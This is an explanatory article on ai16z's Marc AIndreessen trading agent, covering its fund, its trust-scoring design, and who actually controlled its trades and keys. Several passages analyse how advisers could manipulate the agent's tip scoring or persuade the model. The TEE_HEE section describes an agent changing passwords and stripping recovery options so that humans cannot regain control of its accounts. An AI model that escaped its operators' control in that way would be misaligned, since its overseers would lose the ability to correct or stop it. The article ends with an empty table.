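# Marc AIndreessen, the AI investor of ai16z (later ElizaOS): what it was said to do and who ran the trading

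## The ai16z fund and what its AI investor was said to do

ai16z was a cryptocurrency project that the San Francisco programmer Shaw Walters started in October 2024. It raised a small investment fund and presented an AI agent called Marc AIndreessen as the fund's manager. An agent, in this sense, is a program in which a language model reads messages and data and can take actions such as posting or trading. This one parodied Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the fund's name played on a16z, the firm's usual abbreviation. The firm had no part in it. AI Marc, as the project called the agent for short, posted on the social network X as @pmairca. In January 2025 the project renamed itself ElizaOS, after Eliza, the open-source software on which AI Marc ran.

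### How a fund on Daos.fun worked

The fund existed on Solana, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Solana has its own currency, SOL, and anyone can issue and trade other tokens on it. Many of these tokens are memecoins, which have no business behind them and whose prices follow jokes and attention. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that pools money on a blockchain and gives its token holders a say in how the money is used.

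The website Daos.fun let people run small funds in this form. According to SolanaFloor's *From Memecoins to Meme Hedge Funds*, a developer known as baoskee launched it on 26 September 2024. Karen (2024), in *daos.fun*, an article for Foresight News, described the rules. Creators came in by invitation only. Each one set a fundraising target, an end date and a management fee, and then had a week to collect the SOL, with every buyer paying the same price. If the raise succeeded, the buyers received the fund's tokens and the creator took charge of the money and could put it into whatever Solana tokens or services looked promising. (The creator's share was 90% of the SOL, in the wording of the rules that a member of the project's chat server quoted in ElizaOS's *workgroups-general 2025-01-18* (2025).)

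From then on the fund's tokens traded on the site. Holders could sell at any time as long as the tokens' total value was more than the amount originally raised. After three months to a year the fund expired. Its wallet froze, and holders could destroy their tokens in exchange for a share of what the wallet held.

The creator also kept part of any profit. SolanaFloor reported that the creator and the investors each got half, but ai16z said in a recap of its first week that its own share was 8%. The terms may have varied from fund to fund.

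These rules did not require an AI, but buyers had to trust whoever had created the fund, and that trust turned out to be the weak point of the fund model. According to Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun* (2026), when baoskee stopped launching new funds in April 2026, he complained of managers who sold their tokens after a raise or bought their own.

### Degen Spartan AI and the launch

Walters told the *DCo Podcast* (2024) that he had played in a touring band and worked as a sound engineer in New York before he turned to programming. He then spent several years working on virtual worlds and agents. He became known for Degen Spartan AI, an agent that imitated a well-known crypto poster who had quit Twitter, now X. In an interview with the podcast Bankless, translated in *Dialogue with ai16z founder Shaw* (Yuliya, 2024), Walters said that an acquaintance called Skely missed the old poster, and that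 he told Skely he had the technology to bring him back. The agent wrote so rudely that many readers suspected a team of people was behind it. In some posts, it called memecoins scams and Walters a fraud. It had its own token, degenai.

Walters met baoskee through Skely. After a long conversation with the founder of Jupiter, a trading service on Solana, he came up with the idea of a fully autonomous AI investor that would not run off with the money. The fund opened on Daos.fun on 24 October 2024 and was set to run for one year. Walters said it sold out in 20 minutes, before he could buy any tokens.

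Sources conflict on how much ai16z raised. In the translated interview, Walters gives the goal as 4,420 SOL. Karen, Solana Compass and the *DCo Podcast* notes all give 420.69 SOL, which is almost certainly right because it fits individual purchases. Karen reported that someone had bought 47.54 million tokens for 20 SOL. If the buyers in the raise shared one billion tokens, 20 SOL out of 420.69 would have bought 47.54 million, while 20 SOL out of 4,420 would have bought about 4.5 million. In a post reprinted in ai16z's recap, another buyer, Elijah, wrote that 80 SOL had bought 17% of the supply. This also fits a raise of 420.69 SOL if the total supply was 1.1 billion tokens, as Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* reports. Karen also named a different fund, kotopia, as the largest raise on the site, at nearly 4,207 SOL, but a 4,420 SOL raise by ai16z would have been larger. Karen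 valued kotopia's raise at $740,000, so ai16z's 420.69 SOL was worth about $74,000. The 4,420 SOL figure may be a transcription or translation error.

### How Eliza made the character

Eliza is software that connects a language model to platforms such as X and the chat service Discord. ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024) summarizes a public question session in which Walters and a colleague explained that Degen Spartan AI used Llama 70B, one of the models Meta gives away. They avoided OpenAI's GPT-4 because its "voice" was too recognizable. For AI Marc, they wanted to train a model on Andreessen's writings.

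The personality came from a character file, a structured text file that a person writes. It holds a biography, background stories (the "lore"), sample conversations and style instructions, and can also hold a stock of knowledge. According to the project's notes on *character.json*, five random lines of the biography and random pieces of lore go into the model's input each time the agent responds. The randomness keeps the posts from sounding alike. The source material for AI Marc was public. ElizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, a project page on the character, reproduces Andreessen's biography from his firm's website as lore and links to his essays.

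Three other kinds of component let a character do more than talk. ai16z's *Key Concepts in Eliza* defines them roughly as follows.

- Providers fetch outside information, such as the time or a token price, and add it to what the model reads.
- Actions are pieces of code that carry out a task. The program triggers one when the conversation calls for it.
- Evaluators run after the program has stored an exchange. They extract facts worth keeping and save them for later.

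In an interview in ChainCatcher's *Top Dialogue*, Walters used a pizza order to explain the division of labour between evaluators, providers and actions. An evaluator picks the customer's name and address out of the chat, a provider supplies them when the order comes up, and an "order pizza" action places the order. Buying a token works the same way. The model needs the wallet's balance and the market price, and someone must have written a swap action that it can call.

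The model chooses among actions that programmers have given it, and without a working swap action, even a well-informed character can only talk about trading. In *Eliza*, a paper on the software, Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) stressed that every part of the software is an ordinary program under its user's full control. An agent built with it can run for days without being prompted, but whoever operates the server can still edit the character file, remove an action or switch the agent off.

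### What worked at launch

Walters demonstrated the bot publicly the day after the launch. According to the project's notes on the session, ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), it could post on X, reply to posts, search the site for topics and write something new every few hours, all without human input "except to fix the occasional issues". But according to the same notes, the team was still working on the parts needed for a token swap (wallet balances, token prices, market data and a swap action), and some of the coding was done live during the session.

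Other project records are consistent with this. ElizaOS's *October 21-27, 2024* (2024), an automated digest of the project's Discord server, reports that developers merged code for trading and wallets on 23 October and tested the wallet's connection to Jupiter on the 25th, after the fund had sold out. In the question session on the 27th, a question was asked about where the agents lived, and the answer was "test servers and local development".

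### What the project claimed

The project's public descriptions of this agent varied in tense. The fund's page on Daos.fun, as quoted in Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*, used the present tense. The launch manifesto, which ai16z (2024) published on 24 October under the signature "Marc AIndreessen, Founding AI", mostly used the future tense, as did a Discord announcement the next day and the passage on trading in the project's FAQ. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) brought the FAQ passage to a wider audience.

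| Where | The claim | When it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fund page on Daos.fun (quoted by Protos) | "AI VC fund, fully managed by Marc AIndreessen" | Now |
| Manifesto, 24 October (ai16z) | The fund "will operate with a high degree of autonomy" | In its "early stages" |
| Same manifesto | The AI runs fully on the blockchain, inside a sealed processor | "Ultimate goal" |
| Discord, 25 October (ElizaOS) | A bot will hold and trade degenai tokens for the DAO | Future, no date |
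| FAQ (quoted by The Block) | AI Marc will be able to trade autonomously, with human intervention "minimized" | "In the near future" |
| Question session, 27 October (ai16z) | Live trading with real assets | After technical tests and a period of pretend trades |

Anyone who read all of this could work out that AI Marc was not yet trading, but not from the fund's page alone, which was where people bought the token. At least one writer took the present tense literally: blocmates' *A beginner's guide to daos.fun* said that close to $1 million was "being autonomously traded by a random AI agent". The manifesto's promise of a high degree of autonomy from the early stages is also hard to reconcile with a bot on a test server. Even the FAQ was inconsistent, describing the scoring of investment tips in the present tense while Walters was still telling followers that he was working on it.

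The project later became somewhat more careful in its claims. ElizaOS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from around December 2024, still said that AI agents led ai16z, but added that humans would influence their decisions "for now".

Walters also set the agent a goal that made trading more important than the part of it that already worked. "The goal is not to make an AI parody of Marc Andreessen," he wrote on X. The goal was to beat Andreessen at what he did best. ForkLog quoted a longer passage of the post, in which he said that a crude copy that tweeted was easy to make, but a compelling agent had to play the game its community was playing. According to the notes of 25 October, he thought an AI version of Andreessen would only be authentic if it outperformed the real one financially.

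### Andreessen's posts and the two values of the fund

People who traded AI-themed memecoins already knew of Andreessen. In July 2024 he had given $50,000 to Andy Ayrey, the developer of an agent called Truth Terminal, whose posts later inspired a token, GOAT, that peaked at a value above $900 million. On the weekend after ai16z launched, Andreessen noticed the bot that imitated him. He wrote "GAUNTLET THROWN" on X above a screenshot of its profile, which contained the challenge to outdo him. In another post, about the fund's cartoon avatar, he wrote, "Hey, I have that T-shirt." The rush of visitors reportedly crashed Daos.fun.

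The Block reported that the token's market capitalization rose to $96.6 million, then fell to about $50 million by the afternoon of Sunday, 27 October. The 20 SOL purchase Karen described, about $3,500 at the time, was worth $2.3 million three days later. The fund had about 6,800 token holders within its first week.

The fund held around $1 million. Market capitalization is the price of one token times the number of tokens, so it measures what traders paid one another for a place in the fund, not money the fund had or could invest. At the peak, buyers paid nearly $100 for every dollar of assets behind the token. Protos confused market capitalization with assets when it wrote that the fund's assets had fallen to $37 million.

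The gap between the token's market value and the fund's assets could persist because no new tokens were on offer at asset value on Daos.fun once the raise was over. In many ordinary funds, newcomers can buy new shares from the manager at the value of the holdings, so few people will pay an existing holder a hundred times that. Holders also could not exchange their tokens for the underlying assets until the fund expired a year later. Until then, the price could rise or fall with the attention the token received. Karen put the ratio of market value to assets at 58 on 28 October, after the first fall. The gap later narrowed but remained wide. In December the token had a total market value of about $800 million while the DAO managed $21 million, according to Decentralised.co's *Ep 28- From Mixing Music to Teaching Computers to Trade*.

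The Block found that the $1 million consisted mainly of degenai, the token of Walters's own earlier agent. Buyers had put in only about $74,000 worth of SOL, so most of the value must have come from elsewhere. The notes of 25 October suggest that it came from "a large amount" of degenai moved into the DAO for AI Marc to hold and eventually trade. The assets were therefore largely a gift, valued at a memecoin's market price, and were not evidence of the agent's skill. ai16z was also to spend its management fee and its share of profits on buying more degenai, which tied Walters's two projects together. Daos.fun's accounting was unreliable too. SolanaFloor noticed that the site credited the fund with $232 billion of a rival token whose entire market capitalization was $106,000.

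Someone issued a third token, called pmairca after the agent's account on X, and 4.2% of it ended up with the DAO. ai16z labelled the coin "UNOFFICIAL" in its recap.

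## How the agent was meant to decide whose advice to follow

AI Marc was meant to take investment tips from people who held the ai16z token. Some tips would be bad or dishonest, so the project designed a system for deciding whose advice to follow, which it called the marketplace of trust. Each adviser would have a trust score based on how much money AI Marc would have made by following that person's earlier tips.

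Many memecoin traders get their ideas from influencers, known in crypto as key opinion leaders or KOLs, who may own the tokens they recommend or take payment for promoting them. In ai16z's first-week recap, Walters asked readers to imagine KOLs without perverse incentives. Skely, who was helping the team, argued that an AI had no reason to cheat its followers because it had no use for a Lamborghini. But the agent would still get its tips from people, who did have reasons to cheat.

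### From a tip to a score

The notes that ai16z published on its public sessions of 25 and 27 October 2024 describe roughly these steps:

1. A member who holds enough ai16z tokens to enter AI Marc's private chat posts a token's contract address, which identifies it on the blockchain, and states a level of confidence.
2. The system records a paper trade, meaning a pretend purchase at the real price.
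3. It follows the price and works out what AI Marc would have gained or lost.
4. The member's trust score rises or falls. A wrong tip costs little if the member gave it with low confidence and a lot if the member gave it with high confidence.
5. AI Marc weighs the member's next tip by the trust score and by the number of ai16z tokens the member holds.

According to ElizaOS's project page on the character, scores run from 0 to 1 and appear as a number out of 100. A public leaderboard would show usernames and scores but no wallets.

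The penalty for misplaced confidence discourages advisers from calling every tip a certainty. But if that were the only incentive, they would learn to claim low confidence every time, so high confidence also needs some reward, possibly a larger purchase. The Solana software that Gao and colleagues described calculates how much SOL to spend at low, medium and high conviction, and spends nothing at "none".

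In this design, the language model only has to recognize a tip in the chat, and the weight given to the tip is then mostly a matter of arithmetic. But the project's FAQ suggested that people could also persuade the agent directly. Asked whether the agent could invest in a reader's project, ElizaOS answered, "Yes, if you make a convincing argument." A trust score offers little protection against someone who is good at persuading a language model.

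### The published formula

The project did publish a scoring formula. It appears as sample code in ElizaOS's *Trust Engine*, a documentation page for developers, and amounts to this:

trust score = 100 × (0.30 S + 0.20 P + 0.20 C + 0.15 (1 − R) + 0.15 T)

| Term | What it measures | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| S | Share of the adviser's tips that succeeded | 30 points |
| P | Average performance of the tokens, converted to a common scale | 20 points |
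| C | Consistency of the adviser's record | 20 points |
| R | Riskiness of the tips (lower is better) | 15 points |
| T | How recently the adviser was active | 15 points |

The weights add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 100 if each term runs from 0 to 1.

The page is better evidence of what the developers intended than of what they ran. It has no code for converting P or calculating T, and no definition of a successful tip. Its rules for leaving a position cover sudden crashes, suspicious trading volume and large losses, but not taking a profit. A memecoin can double in an hour and be worthless the next day, so the timing of the pretend sale could decide whether a tip counts as good or bad. Some of the sample code also would not work as written. One function passes a token's address to a risk check that needs the token's whole trading record.

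The formula also leaves out two things the project had promised, the adviser's confidence and token holdings. ElizaOS's notes on the trust database confirm that the software can store a "virtualConfidence" value for each adviser, but the formula never uses it. The formula doesn't directly count the number of tips either, so someone with one lucky tip gets the same 30 points for success as someone who was right 50 times out of 50.

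An older version of the page, ai16z's *Trust Engine System*, has no weights but lists fixed penalties for the adviser when particular things go wrong. The largest, −1.0, is for a rug pull, in which a token's creators take the buyers' money and disappear. The penalty is −0.8 for a scam, −0.4 for a rapid collapse in price and −0.2 for suspicious activity. In the later version, these events lead the software to reject the token, and the fixed penalties are gone.

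### An illustration with two advisers

Suppose Ana is a good adviser with few tokens and Ben is a poor adviser with many. All the numbers here are invented. The last row multiplies each adviser's score by their holdings. ai16z promised in the launch manifesto that each member's weight would be "proportional to their stake", and this is the simplest reading of that promise.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
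| S (success) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| P (performance) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C (consistency) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R (risk) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| T (recent activity) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trust score | 76 | 46 |
| ai16z tokens held | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Score × tokens | 760,000 | 46,000,000 |

Ana has the better score by 30 points, but Ben's advice carries about 60 times as much weight.

Better scoring would not fix this. The formula gives 15 points to anyone who has been active very recently, so active advisers' scores can differ by a factor of at most 100/15, or about 6.7, while their token holdings can differ by a factor of thousands. An active member with seven times as many tokens as a perfect adviser would outweigh that adviser even after being wrong every time.

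The real distribution of tokens was very unequal. Elijah, the early buyer, held 16% of the supply when the token had about 6,800 holders, roughly 1,100 times the average holding. He was giving most of it away to support developers, but the 5% he planned to keep was still 340 times the average. A rule that gave less weight to large holdings, such as a cap, would have reduced the problem. Performance and holdings are the "two balancing factors" in the notes of 25 October, which include no method for combining them.

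The manifesto presented counting holdings as a safeguard against manipulation, and it works against one kind. Anyone can open 100 chat accounts for free, but splitting the same tokens among them brings no extra influence. A second argument for the rule is that large holders lose more when the fund loses money, but I think this is weaker than it looks, for reasons given below.

Walters distrusted this kind of influence in other settings. In the interview that Yuliya translated, he complained that traditional DAOs reward people just for holding tokens and that early holders end up with too much. He wanted to value contributions over "mere token holding".

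### Ways to cheat

The simplest way for an adviser to cheat would be to recommend a token they already own. Suppose an adviser who holds 1% of ai16z gets the fund to spend $10,000 on a worthless token. The adviser's share of the loss is $100, but they could make thousands by selling their own tokens as the fund buys. A stake in the fund is therefore a weak deterrent unless it is very large.

The project's plans for openness could have made this easier. According to the FAQ, AI agents would publish their reasoning and how convinced they were before trading. That would help people check AI Marc's decisions, but it would also let anyone buy the token first and sell it to the fund at a higher price. Keeping wallets off the leaderboard involved a similar trade-off, since readers could not use it to see whether advisers owned what they recommended.

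A few friends could also push up the price of a thinly traded token after one of them posted a tip on it, and the paper trade would then show a profit. The sample code has a filter for unsuitable tokens, with four low standards: at least $1,000 of liquidity (the money available for trading the token), at least 100 holders, at least $500 of daily trading volume and no single holder with more than 20%. But the code checks only liquidity, so a token that belonged almost entirely to one person could pass.

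Even with honest advisers, paper trades overstate the profits from small tokens, because they don't move the price. On Solana, people often trade through pools that hold two currencies and raise a token's price as buyers take it out. At the $1,000 minimum, such a pool might contain $500 of SOL and $500 of the token. A $500 paper trade at the quoted price would record buying every token in the pool, but a real $500 order would get only half of them, at twice the quoted price on average, before fees. Trust scores based on paper trades would thus favour people who recommended tiny tokens, whose apparent profits the fund could not have collected.

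Finally, an adviser could give good advice for months and then use the resulting trust to sell the fund something worthless. In the same interview, Walters said of abuse in general that there were protective mechanisms and that abusers would lose credibility. But if an adviser with 30 successes in 40 tips then gave one ruinous tip, their success rate would fall only from 75% to about 73%, which would lower their score by roughly half a point out of 100. The terms for performance, consistency and risk could fall further, but the published formula has no specific penalty for betrayal. The older page's −1.0 for a rug pull would be a much stronger deterrent if the software subtracted it directly from a score between 0 and 1. Even then, it would matter little to someone who had already made enough money to leave, or who could return under another name.

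### The project's remedies

The project's page on AI Marc lists most of these dangers as possible problems, including information asymmetry, gaming, collusion and "social issues". It proposes diversity, reputation staking, anomaly detection, moderation and auditing as remedies, but does not explain how any of them would work.

The older trust engine page suggests limiting how many tips a person can give in a given period and checking that their Telegram account and wallet are both genuine. These measures would slow down anyone flooding the system or using many names. The page lists machine-learning fraud detection only as a future improvement. The later page has a function for investigating anomalies, which collects an adviser's history and passes it to an analysis step that the page does not include.

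Reputation staking usually means that people put up money they will lose if they prove wrong or dishonest. This would deter an adviser from cheating once and leaving. An undated community proposal, *Composite Agent Trust Scores (CATS)*, shows how hard such a system is to design. It dealt with ratings of agents and people rather than investment tips. An agent would lock up tokens to rate another, with a larger amount signaling more conviction. The agent could later take back all but 0.69 of an ai16z token, which was worth about 50 cents in December 2024. The proposal included no forfeit for a false rating, so anyone who could spare the tokens for a while could have lied at little cost.

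### What the project delivered

A few weeks after the launch, the system was at most a limited test. According to a summary of the project's Discord chat, *ideas-feedback-rants 2024-11-05* (2024), one participant explained that trust scores were for verified partners and that access would widen once a first version had been tested. Three days later, ai16z described the scoring system as "in progress".

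In December, Walters said in the translated interview that AI Marc was in closed testing and that people could ask Skely for access to its chat. He also mentioned a trust leaderboard and said the team was writing a white paper, "Marketplace of Trust", which he expected to be ready by the end of the year. The FAQ from about the same time still described the marketplace as in development ("We're developing"). Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind ‘ai16z’ AI agent project* also described it as still to come, "once the platform is public". The article mainly reported that Eliza Labs, the company behind the project, had given Stanford University more than $250,000 for research that would include trust mechanisms for AI agents.

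ElizaOS's undated web page *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* used less cautious wording. It said in the present tense that agents gave trust scores to "everyone that interacts with them", and it put the number of partners at the time at more than 45,000.

Developers wrote code for a leaderboard and stored it under the name "trust_scoreboard". But ElizaOS's *AI16Z Partners Lounge* describes a ranking by assets and by profit or loss, and doesn't mention trust scores. A ranking by assets shows who is rich, but the original design had kept wallet information off the leaderboard to avoid perverse incentives.

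There is no sign that the white paper came out. The January 2025 paper on Eliza by Gao and colleagues names a component that manages trust scores and shows a token swap that stops if the score is too low, but it gives no formula for the score. In an October 2025 interview, a year after the launch, Walters described the marketplace as still under construction. When someone on the project's Discord asked for a white paper in March 2026, a participant named Odilitime replied that the token had no traditional one and linked to the development roadmap and an academic paper (ElizaOS, 2026).

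Part of the idea became software that other people could install. ElizaOS's *Social Alpha Plugin* describes an add-on that records positive and negative comments about tokens and scores the people who make them by their past accuracy. An agent can consult those scores when making decisions. The description does not mention penalties for overconfidence or extra weight for large holders.

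## What traded, and what people still controlled

A trust score could at most help AI Marc choose whose tip to prefer. To buy on that tip, a program also had to set an amount, send an order to an exchange and sign it with the private key to the fund's wallet. A person could do any of these steps instead, and the trade would look the same on the blockchain.

### The three phases

In a question session on 27 October 2024, someone asked the team when AI Marc would start trading. The team answered with a three-phase plan, which ai16z's notes list without dates: testing the technology, paper trading, and live trading with real assets. Orders would go through Jupiter, and basic trades would come before complex strategies.

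The first phase produced a result within two weeks. On 8 November, ai16z reported that AI Marc had made its first token swap, on a test wallet. The swap shows that the code could send a working order, but not that the agent had picked the token or had access to the fund's money.

The second phase is harder to date. A later version of the project's FAQ, ai16z's *FAQ and Support*, still described the first phase as "in progress". The second would then run for "a couple weeks", with real-money trading to begin shortly afterwards. When the news site Decrypt quoted the FAQ to the same effect in a profile, the token was already worth over $500 million, although the FAQ still described real-money trading as a future step.

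Some paper trading probably took place. In an undated talk by Eliza Labs, AlphaGrowth's *NEAR AI Office Hours #39*, the speaker said that in "our testing" about 10 to 20% of people seemed to be significantly better traders than the rest. That could mean there were skilled traders for the marketplace of trust to identify, but some people will finish well ahead even in a group that picks tokens at random. Telling skill from luck requires checking their later tips.

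### Was AI Marc trading?

In the interview that Yuliya translated, published on 12 December 2024, Walters said that AI Marc was already trading. He called it "an autonomous investment agent" and said that it managed about $8 million in some 800 tokens, though it was still in closed testing.

That is an average of $10,000 per token, and many of the tokens were gifts. Under the project's "tribute" program, teams that built on Eliza gave the DAO some of their own tokens. A Discord digest from ElizaOS mentions shares of 5 to 10%. A portfolio of 800 tokens is therefore weak evidence that anyone, human or AI, made 800 investment decisions. The $8 million is also well below the $21 million that Decentralised.co estimated for the whole DAO in the same month. AI Marc may have had only part of the fund, or prices may have moved between the two estimates.

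Other statements from the same weeks described the trading as still to come. Four days after the interview appeared, Blockworks wrote that the DAO's assets "are set to be traded" by the bot. On 3 January 2025, a member of the project's Discord server asked when AI Marc would start trading, and a participant called shakejr replied, "No timeframe on when he will start trading." Yet shakejr also told another member that the project's two agents "trade their portfolio". In the partners' channel, someone asked when AI Marc would trade around the clock and got no answer. Jin, a team member, said in the same channel that major promotion would wait until the autonomous traders were operational.

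In early 2025, one page of the project's website had the same inconsistency. ElizaOS wrote that AI agents used the DAO's assets, then worth more than $25 million, to carry out "precise trade strategies". Further down the page, it listed the "autonomous investor" among the things the team was "continuing to work on". In March, ElizaOS (2025) still listed autonomous investing as a to-do for DegenAI, the sister agent.

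These statements are easier to reconcile if "trading" referred to both a program that sold tokens the fund already had and an agent that would choose new investments from people's tips. The project described the selling program fairly specifically, and that program had apparently made some trades. There is much less evidence that the agent ever handled real money.

### How the selling worked

ElizaOS set out the selling rules under the heading "Liquidation Phase" on its project page about AI Marc, which is undated but links to material from late 2024. The rules' main input was a token's trading volume over the previous 24 hours.

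- Below $500,000, the program sold small amounts of a token in random order. Each sale was for at most $500, and sales were at least five hours apart.
- Above $500,000, the program sold when other people bought. Each sale was a random 20 to 40% of the incoming purchase, so if someone bought 1 SOL's worth of a token, the program sold 0.2 to 0.4 SOL's worth.

Under the first rule, the fund could sell at most $2,400 of a token per day on average. Selling a $100,000 holding would take 200 sales over about 41 days. Selling an average holding of $10,000 would take about four days.

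Selling slowly makes sense for thinly traded memecoins, but the $500 limit was the same for every token below the line. In a token with $400,000 of daily volume, $2,400 is 0.6% of a day's trading, which few people would notice, but it is almost half the trading in a token with $5,000 of daily volume. The rule therefore gave the least protection to the smallest tokens, which were probably common among the gifts.

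The second rule also limits the damage from selling. If a buyer puts 1 SOL into a trading pool and the program then takes out 0.3 SOL, the pool still has 0.7 SOL more than before. The price is therefore higher than before the purchase, though lower than it would have been without the sale. The program could sell continuously without ever pushing the price below its level before the latest purchase.

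The program could also sell much faster. If a token had just over $500,000 of daily volume and half of that was purchases, the program would sell $50,000 to $100,000 a day, roughly 20 to 40 times as much as it would if the volume were just under $500,000. It would sell the entire $100,000 holding in one or two days.

According to the same page, 70% of profits went into buying ai16z's own token, and the fund had bought more than 200,000 so far. This is the most specific sign that real trades took place. At the December price of about 73 cents, 200,000 tokens would have cost $146,000, which implies profits of about $210,000. The price may have been lower when the fund bought, and the page does not define profit. If profit meant everything earned from selling gifts, which had cost the fund nothing, the program had sold less than 3% of an $8 million portfolio.

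The purchases were a bad deal for holders who planned to keep the token until the fund expired and collect a share of its assets. At December's market value, about 38 times the fund's assets, each dollar spent on ai16z bought back a claim to less than three cents of assets. But the purchases supported the token's price, which helped holders who wanted to sell.

### Rules or judgment

As documented, this selling was rule-based automation that didn't require a language model. An ordinary program could do it with a volume figure, a clock and a random number generator. ElizaOS wrote that the strategies used "multiple metrics", but volume is the only one it named.

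A language model could still have made decisions at an earlier step. Walters said in the December interview that AI Marc sold assets when the market was doing badly and held them when it was doing well. That assessment of the market may have come from a language model, a simple price threshold, or Walters himself. He also said that the team was still developing automated strategies with partners.

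Fixed rules are useful for trading because people can test them in advance and nobody can use persuasion to trigger a timed sale early. But they differ greatly from the role described in the project's FAQ, where ElizaOS called AI Marc the "shot caller". The FAQ also said that AI Marc had a network of assistants, "human or AI", who could influence its decisions.

The larger gap is that the project page has a rule for buying ai16z but none for choosing new investments, which is most of what a venture capitalist does. The page numbers its "Liquidation Phase" as 1 but has no number 2. Tips could not have filled the gap at first, because the marketplace of trust was to start with "no actual token custody or trades".

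The project promised to publish the agent's reasoning before each trade and to provide a dashboard, both of which could have given better evidence of its judgment. In ai16z's *discussion 2024-10-27* (2024), a digest of the Discord chat, a participant called coinwitch told a buyer that a dashboard would let people follow the trades and understand how the AI made its decisions. When a member asked in January whether AI Marc's profits and losses would be visible, shakejr did not mention a dashboard and replied that they should be easy to track because "we have his wallet". This probably meant that people knew the wallet's address, which would let them see the trades but not the reasons for them.

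Whatever program placed the orders, people made some of the large decisions about the portfolio, including which tokens to sell and what the money was for. In late January 2025, members of the Discord server objected to the DAO selling tokens that partner projects had given it. According to ElizaOS, Walters explained the sales as an emergency measure to protect the project's own token and pay for development, which had a budget of $3 million a year. A more detailed ElizaOS digest from the same day records him saying that the team had filtered the tokens by certain criteria. The members rejected the proposal, and Walters cancelled it.

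### Who held the keys

Custody of a wallet means control of its private keys. Solana accepts a transaction if it is signed with the right key, and the blockchain does not record whether a person or a program signed it.

Orb Markets, a website for looking up Solana accounts, lists the transfers, swaps and holdings of an address labelled "Ai16z DAO Fund". An investigator could check whether its sales followed the published pattern of $500 or less at intervals of at least five hours. A close match over several weeks would be good evidence that a program was placing the orders, but the public record would not show who could stop the program or move the money some other way.

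The code is similarly limited as evidence, because even a complete code repository would show only what the software could do, not which version was running or what the operators did by hand. The project page links to a list of milestones in a repository called pmarca, which suggests that AI Marc had some software of its own. Its sister agent, DegenAI, apparently had none at that stage, since Odilitime, a developer, described it on 3 January as "just a vanilla Eliza".

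Under Daos.fun's rules, the fund's creator controlled the money. At launch, the agents ran on test servers and developers' own machines. A program that signs trades by itself must be able to read its signing key, and on an ordinary server the administrator can usually read it too. Eliza's users kept their passwords and access keys in a settings file called .env. ElizaOS's *stage 2024-11-27* (2024), notes on a public session, records one participant asking whether to encrypt that file. The names of the people who could use the fund's own key are not on record.

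The project did set up shared control for a separate pool of money. After Elijah gave away tokens amounting to 11% of the ai16z supply, ai16z reported that the funds for creators and developers were in a multisig wallet, which needs signatures from several keys before money can leave. This protects against one dishonest keyholder, but it divides control among people rather than giving it to an AI. If all the tokens were still there in December, they were worth about $88 million at that month's prices, or four times what the DAO managed.

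The agents' wallets seem to have had no such protection. In March 2025, ElizaOS (2025) listed it as a task to "explore multi-sig or split key solutions for agent wallet control". (Splitting a key gives several people one piece each, so that nobody can sign alone.)

In June 2025, eight months after the launch, token holders were still arguing about which wallets belonged to the fund. Members of the Discord server reported that about 40 million degenai had moved from the DAO's treasury to a personal wallet, and that someone had then begun selling. According to ElizaOS, they pointed to about 3 million sold in a single day, when the token reached a new low. A participant called Kenk replied that nobody had confirmed the wallet as the DAO's, and a member answered that the wallet had transacted with the DAO before. The suspicion remained unproven. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025), the project's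 own summary from 24 June, noted a lack of official communication.

### What a sealed processor would have changed

To solve the custody problem, the project planned to use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. Under the plan of 27 October, the TEE would generate the agent's private keys so that no developer ever saw them. The goal was "fully autonomous agents without developer control". The notes mention a partnership with the project TreasureDAO for the infrastructure.

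The AI company Nous Research explained why a promise not to interfere is not enough. As long as a developer has an account's password, the developer can post as the AI or delete its posts, and followers can't tell. Promising to forget the password doesn't help either, because nobody can check that a person has forgotten something. With members of the Teleport and Flashbots teams, Nous built an agent called TEE_HEE to demonstrate a solution:

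1. A program inside the TEE took over an email account, checked that it had no recovery options and changed the password to one that it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to the agent's Twitter account and changed the password and the linked email address. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, each of which could have let a person back in.
3. It obtained permission to post through Twitter's official interface and then posted every 30 minutes.

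The wallet was simpler, since the TEE could generate a private key and never release it. The processor also produced a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the software inside the TEE. Anyone could build the published code and check whether its fingerprint matched the one in the certificate. This step, called remote attestation, lets outsiders verify the arrangement without trusting the developers.

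TEE_HEE still depended on people in some ways. Its makers could switch off the machine, and the TEE was set to reveal the account's credentials to them after seven days. The language model ran outside the TEE, through OpenRouter, a service the makers had to trust.

To use a TEE, ai16z would also have had to move its assets to a new wallet, because copying a key into a TEE doesn't make it secret if a person has already seen it. A TEE can also only prove which program is in control. If AI Marc had run inside one with just the selling rules, outsiders could have verified that nobody was interfering with a program that sold on a timer.

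There is no sign that AI Marc's wallet ever moved into a TEE. In the 27 November session, a participant asked whether the TEE project had made progress. In March 2025, the to-do list that included autonomous investing for DegenAI also had an item to "investigate" the TEE service from the company Phala.

### When the activity ended

It is unclear when AI Marc started or stopped trading, and the end of its posting is not well documented either. Eliza connected to X through the same interface as an ordinary web browser, which Walters said avoided a fee of $5,000 a month. This also meant the agents could post only as long as X allowed it.

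By the summer of 2025, X had suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs and Walters. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* reported that Eliza Labs had complied with a cease-and-desist order, but that X refused to restore the accounts. Eliza Labs sued in August, alleging that X had used its talks with Eliza Labs to extract technical information while X's sister company xAI brought out a competing product. The article does not mention AI Marc's own account, @pmairca, so it is unclear whether the agent could still post.

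According to ElizaOS's FAQ, holders were to receive the fund's donated tokens when its one-year term ended on 24 October 2025, although coinwitch had said a year earlier that the project might extend the term. It is unclear what the holders received, if anything. In August 2026, Walters declared the project's token dead and began winding down its foundation, The Block reported in *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

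| Function | What the project promised | What is documented | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
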